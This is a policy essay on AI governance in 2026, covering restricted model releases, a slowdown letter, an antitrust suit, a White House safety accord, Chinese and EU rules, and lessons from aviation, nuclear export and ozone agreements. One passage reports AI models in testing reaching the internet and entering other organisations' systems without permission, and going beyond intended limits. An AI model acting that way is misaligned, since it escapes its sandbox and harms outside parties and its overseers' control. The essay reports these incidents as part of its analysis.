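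OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Bloomberg reported that there were 20 partners, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such limits should not become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date.

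No order forced OpenAI to comply. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that a mandatory permit system would need either a new law or an existing power that the June executive order doesn't invoke. An informal request needs neither, and it leaves a company with nothing specific to challenge in court.

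The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups, in a letter published by ARI (2026), asked Trump to release it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. Secret rules about who gets early access are harder to justify. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's. Nobody outside the process could check whether this had happened. Critics of concentration worry about officials having this kind of power over a few companies.

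*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor, raises a different objection, that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The delays of 12 and 19 days were each less than a tenth of a seven-month lead, so the direct effect was small. The larger effect may be on foreign customers, because a bank that lost Fable overnight has a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup.

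### How foreign governments responded

Before the shutdown, Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. Winter-Levy notes that the American order cut them off less than two weeks later. A company can therefore keep a promise of access only as long as its government allows it to.

Foreign governments could also lose their part in safety testing, which would leave fewer independent testers. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

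Dependence on America did not turn most governments against it. On 26 June, while the order was still in force, the State Department listed nearly three dozen countries that had signed a declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Ten countries had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group behind the declaration, that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They had probably been negotiating since before the shutdown, so the timing shows only that the shutdown didn't deter them. Other governments looked for ways to depend less on America, and seven European countries launched a joint laboratory in December.

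### The call to slow the frontier

The companies' employees asked for a limit before their chief executives did. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of frontier development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone.

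The letter asks for the ability to slow down but does not ask anyone to do so yet. According to Fortune (2026), it states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier deliberately. In a statement of support quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expects a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay urging AI companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful systems (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement but adds that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

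It probably helped that four men could speak for most of American frontier AI development and had only one government to persuade. But none of them promised to slow down by any particular amount.

Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because a general slowdown would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. How much the concern applies depends on the rule. An expensive licence for every developer would protect the leaders, whereas a limit on only the largest training runs would restrict the leaders first and let followers close the gap.

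### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers would get less and pay more. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

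To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are not normally enough to prove one. Companies may generally lobby the government together for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. The law therefore leaves room for the approach in *Pacing the Frontier* but makes a private pact risky.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

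A safety agreement is easier to reach when there are only a few companies, but so is a price-fixing agreement, as the experiments with competing sellers suggest. Judges and regulators therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a few dominant companies agree to produce less, and they would find it hard to tell a slowdown for safety from one meant to raise prices. A limit set by law would avoid this difficulty and also bind companies that didn't want to join.

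### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

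| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| Independent outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that someone fixes the problems |

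The part about hacking was a response to incidents during AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended limits.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so it doesn't slow the race in his model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says laws may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

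The accord was easy to reach because most frontier AI development was in one country. One president could bring together nearly all the leading American developers. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign, and neither did any foreign company.

Regular outside audits would be an improvement for a company that didn't already have them, but the auditors report to the company's own board. If the board keeps the findings private, neither the public nor rivals can tell whether the company kept its word, and rivals have less reason to hold back. A company is also most tempted to break the accord when skipping a control would put it ahead, which is when the accord matters most.

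The accord mentions future laws, which supports the view that it will matter more. If companies spend a year building audit teams, legislators will have working methods to copy. Basu, however, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. If that is right, the accord could delay a law by making one look unnecessary. It should be easier to judge between these views once it is clear whether Congress or the administration will turn the four layers into enforceable rules.

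### What the United States and China agreed

No Chinese developer signed the accord, and the two governments did not agree on any limit on frontier development in 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American message at February's international summit in New Delhi as a rejection of global governance in favour of each country's "real AI sovereignty". The summit's declaration stresses voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk reports that the first declaration in the series, which both the United States and China signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, focused instead on safety.

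The June executive order mentions foreign adversaries only as a source of threats and theft, and assigns no official to negotiate with them. The most specific public commitment on AI between the United States and China still dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the United States has since gathered its partners in Pax Silica. Officials may have said more to each other in private than either government has announced.

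Only two governments needed to agree on a limit, and they didn't, which is the clearest failure of the simple argument that fewer parties make agreement easier. More careful versions of the argument are consistent with this outcome, because on those versions two rivals hold back only when the danger is high enough. Both governments may still have judged that the danger was low or that the value of winning outweighed it. The withdrawal of Fable also showed that the US government could enforce a limit at home if it ever agreed to one.

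### What China requires of its own developers

China had a form of licensing for AI services well before the United States. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services for the Chinese public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Hundreds of services have done this. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

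A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that Chinese officials look for in a model's training data and answers. The list begins with content that threatens the state or its "core socialist values" and continues with discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The developer has to test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Officials have also published a voluntary framework that discusses people losing control of AI, but the mandatory tests are mainly about what a model tells the public.

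The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use as long as the developer doesn't offer the service to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a dangerous model, or use one to automate its research, without going through the assessment. The rules also do little to constrain a model whose weights foreigners download and run themselves.

Concentration gives Beijing, like Washington, power over every frontier developer in its country. Chinese officials already approve releases, so they could quickly add tests for hacking or biological weapons. This approval system has lasted longer than anything Washington set up in 2026, and the law requires companies to take part. But the government built it largely for political control, and Chinese users can't be sure that officials would put safety ahead of censorship or national strength. Like the American restrictions, the system controls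 the release of models far more than their development.

### What the European Union got from its market

The EU has few frontier developers, but its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

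A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. It asks developers to assess the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which makes it broader than the June executive order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

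European rules can help people outside Europe. A developer that tests a model for European regulators is testing the same model it sells in Brazil or Japan, and training a less safe version for everyone else would rarely make sense. This weakens the claim that only countries with frontier developers can influence safety. It also shows that a third government can add legal duties without adding another competitor to the race.

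The EU's power depends on companies wanting to sell there. They can delay a European launch or skip it, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. The AI Act largely doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own research in America, though these may be the most dangerous. The EU has also come under pressure to relax its rules, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the parts of the Act that cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit.

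The EU also cannot use access to its market to make a company serve European customers. Europeans lost access to Fable and Mythos in June along with everyone else, and the AI Act could not have kept the models running.

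## What aviation, nuclear and ozone agreements show

No limit on frontier AI binds both the United States and China, but governments have agreed on rules for other dangerous products that only a few countries made, such as large aircraft, nuclear equipment and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The results of these rules differed greatly, depending partly on how many producers there were, and partly on who could check them and who gained from restraint.

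### How aviation regulators rely on each other

The two most important regulators of large airliners are America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), because Boeing is American and Airbus is European. The regulator in the maker's home region checks a new design against the safety rules and certifies it. The other regulator then validates that decision by examining selected features, usually the new or unusual ones, and accepting the rest of the first regulator's work.

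Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the US and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, can accept each other's approvals instead of testing everything twice. They came to rely on each other increasingly over time. The FAA (2017) describes a revision that let each side accept more of the other's approvals without any technical involvement. EASA's head later told the European Parliament that his agency had become steadily less involved in projects the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

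Everyone in the aviation industry has a reason to want safe aircraft. A manufacturer loses orders after a crash, and passengers can refuse to fly. A manufacturer can also take more care without giving its rival a permanent lead, which might not be true for an AI developer.

### The 737 MAX as a test

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

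By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing's own engineers, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the United States and nine foreign authorities, noted in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most regulators delegate work and that this need not make aircraft less safe. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently and may have had too few specialists. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did the checks. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture" in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

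Europe's regulator, EASA, also missed the fault when it validated the aircraft. It concentrated on the new features that Boeing and the FAA had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately presented MCAS to it as new or critical. A second regulator that relies on the first to decide what needs checking will tend to miss the same things.

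Brazil's regulator, ANAC, did notice MCAS, and in January 2018, before either crash, it required airlines to train their pilots on it. The American board that assessed training needs did not fully understand MCAS, because the draft pilots' manual no longer described it. Brazil's decision supports the case for independent reviews, though there is no sign that ANAC had found the weakness in the sensor design.

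A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and EASA adopted the order the same day. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the combined death toll to 346.

China grounded the aircraft the next day. Its regulator said that both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported that the order covered 96 aircraft. Europe followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

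China may have had motives besides safety for ordering the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* interpreted the order as a challenge to American authority over aviation, and China was the last major regulator to let the aircraft fly again. A rival government has reason to look for faults that the home regulator would rather not find, and also to exaggerate them.

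### What Europe's separate review added

EASA then stopped relying on the FAA. It says about 20 of its experts spent some 20 months on the 737 MAX (EASA, 2020). They flew their own tests and examined the whole flight control system, which annoyed Boeing and some American officials (Claims Journal, *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives*, 2021).

EASA says the review found that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires. Some results that EASA's pilots got in simulators differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned a type of high-precision approach because tests did not fully show that it was safe, and it got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft less dependent on the sensors.

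EASA's review of the 737 MAX led to mostly the same changes as the FAA's. But it found problems beyond the one that caused the crashes, and it gave foreign passengers a reason to trust the aircraft that didn't depend on the FAA. EASA could do this because it had long experience with Airbus. A country without aircraft engineers could have grounded the 737 MAX but would have struggled to review it.

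The review did not solve Boeing's manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX in flight, and the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) then examined how the FAA oversees Boeing's production.

### Why flying became safer

The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Worldwide, there were about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers in 2017, or 12.2 per billion. The two 737 MAX crashes killed about seven times that many people.

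Concentration alone can't explain the improvement, because the number of main makers of large airliners stayed at two throughout those 20 years. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before that, when there were more makers. Better engines, warning systems and pilot training all helped, as did investigating every serious crash and sharing the findings. Having two makers may have made it easier to apply those findings to most of the world's aircraft.

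### The nuclear suppliers

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and that used heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, preferred to respond with a quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers rather than a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and first met in London in April 1975.

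Even with only seven governments involved, one could hold up the rest. A supplier that insisted on inspections might lose the sale to one that didn't, and American officials worried most about France, which had refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany would attend only if all the main suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was also unlikely to join without France. Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, meet confidentially and leave existing contracts alone.

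The group's 1975 guidelines ask a supplier to do four main things:

- Obtain the buyer's promise not to make nuclear explosives.
- Make sure that the buyer guards the material and equipment.
- Sell items on a "trigger list", such as reactors and heavy water, only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect how the buyer uses them.
- Show restraint in selling equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from used fuel, since either process can produce material for a bomb.

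The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no legal force, and each government applies them through its own export laws. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including those they had built themselves, but France and West Germany refused. The group adopted that condition only in 1992 and 1993, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

### What the suppliers slowed and what they missed

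An American official involved in the talks thought the guidelines closed many loopholes, but warned that they couldn't stop a country from developing its own technology. French sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan had both fallen through by 1978, though direct American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines.

Pakistan found another route through a network run by the engineer A. Q. Khan, which bought parts in Europe for machines that enrich uranium. Some of these parts, such as the inverters that control electric motors, also had ordinary industrial uses, so they were not on the trigger list. In 1978–79, British officials discovered the attempts to buy inverters. By then the group had stopped meeting because its members disagreed about inspections. It resumed regular work only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced.

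Since 1975, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. That is fewer countries than many officials once feared, but the suppliers deserve only part of the credit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of making bomb material also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

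Countries outside the group resented it from the start. France had worried that others would see a "cartel" of nuclear powers, and in 1978 the members let the International Atomic Energy Agency publish the guidelines, partly to answer complaints that the cartel was secret. In 2008 the group made an exception to allow nuclear sales to India, which had never signed the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspections saw this as rewarding India for refusing to do the same.

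The group also grew to 48 members by 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). That makes 1,128 pairs of governments, up from the original 21, and the group still decides by consensus.

The founders also gave up very little. They agreed to limit what other countries could buy, while those with nuclear weapons kept building them. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models or chips away from everyone else. That would be much easier to reach than a limit on their own developers, but it would do nothing to slow a race between the two countries.

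### How producers came to accept the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

The main Western producers made about 810,000 tonnes of the two most common CFCs in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. These bans helped cut the producers' output by about a quarter by 1982, but other uses and demand in other countries kept growing, and by 1987 output was back at its 1974 level.

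The world produced about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. American and Western European companies made roughly three-quarters of that, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world total. DuPont had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. DuPont also expected the American government to restrict CFCs, and an international rule would bind its European rivals too.

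DuPont could drop its opposition to CFC restrictions at little financial risk, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was one of the companies best placed to make substitutes. The substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. European producers had less reason to expect strict rules at home and resisted restrictions for longer.

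The United States also had a strong reason to act even if nobody else did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the long-term costs and benefits, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Other countries cut them too | 3,575 | 21 |

The estimated benefit of acting alone to protect the ozone layer was about 65 times the cost, though the exact figures are uncertain because most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths over more than a century. In most models of an AI race, by contrast, a developer that slows down alone loses its lead and gains little safety.

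### Bringing in the rest of the world

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its richer members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened the limits as evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010 to do the same.

Few countries made CFCs in 1987, but many could have learned to. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers among its members. Members could not import CFCs from these countries from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. The protocol also limited trade in products that contained CFCs.

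China and India still objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It would have $240 million for its first three years if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. By 2001 world use of CFCs had fallen to about 110,000 tonnes, a tenth of its 1986 level.

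Some producers cheated. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, and later traced around half of the rise to eastern China. They detected the cheating by measuring air at distant stations, without entering any factories. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The protocol also unintentionally encouraged the use of some substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

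### What is different about AI

Each success needed more than a small number of producers:

| Success | Other conditions that helped | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer flying | Crashes are visible, and investigators can learn from each one; a crash costs the maker orders | Companies control most of the evidence about failures, and the worst failure might leave no chance to learn |
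| Slower spread of nuclear weapons | Rival powers both wanted to keep others out; bomb material is hard to make | Both leading countries fear misuse, but Chinese developers release open-weight models |
| End of CFCs | Substitutes existed; cutting alone was worthwhile; anyone could measure emissions; trade limits and payments brought in other countries | Chips offer similar power over trade, but the other conditions are mostly missing |

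AI is harder to control than CFCs partly because models can be copied. Every tonne of CFCs had to be manufactured, so closing a plant ended its supply. If an AI company closed, people could still use any copies of its models they had downloaded. It is therefore more important for AI than it was for CFCs that rules take effect early, before a model is trained or released.

Regulation in these fields was also slow compared with the pace of AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took about 17 years to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear sites, and governments took 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to sign the Montreal Protocol. The European review of a single aircraft lasted about 20 months, and a leading AI developer's compute could grow tenfold in that time. An AI regulator would therefore need methods and staff in place before a dangerous model appeared.

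The lack of a safer substitute for frontier models may be the hardest problem. Refrigerators could run on substitutes for CFCs, but the same ability often makes an AI model both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find and fix software flaws can also help someone attack the software. A less capable model could do some of the same work, but a country that wants the most capable model for its armed forces would not accept one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on frontier models for most of their revenue, whereas DuPont sold many products besides CFCs. If researchers found a way to make equally capable models much safer at a modest cost, the situation would be more like that of CFCs, and the leading developers might gain from a rule that required the safer method.

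Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear equipment and CFCs, because they have to be manufactured and few companies can do it. Belfield proposes selling them only to countries with certified AI rules, much like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He also warns that the case for them would weaken if developers could use better algorithms to make dangerous models with far less compute, or could spread training across many sites. Trade limits would also have less effect on China if it learned to make enough of its own advanced chips.
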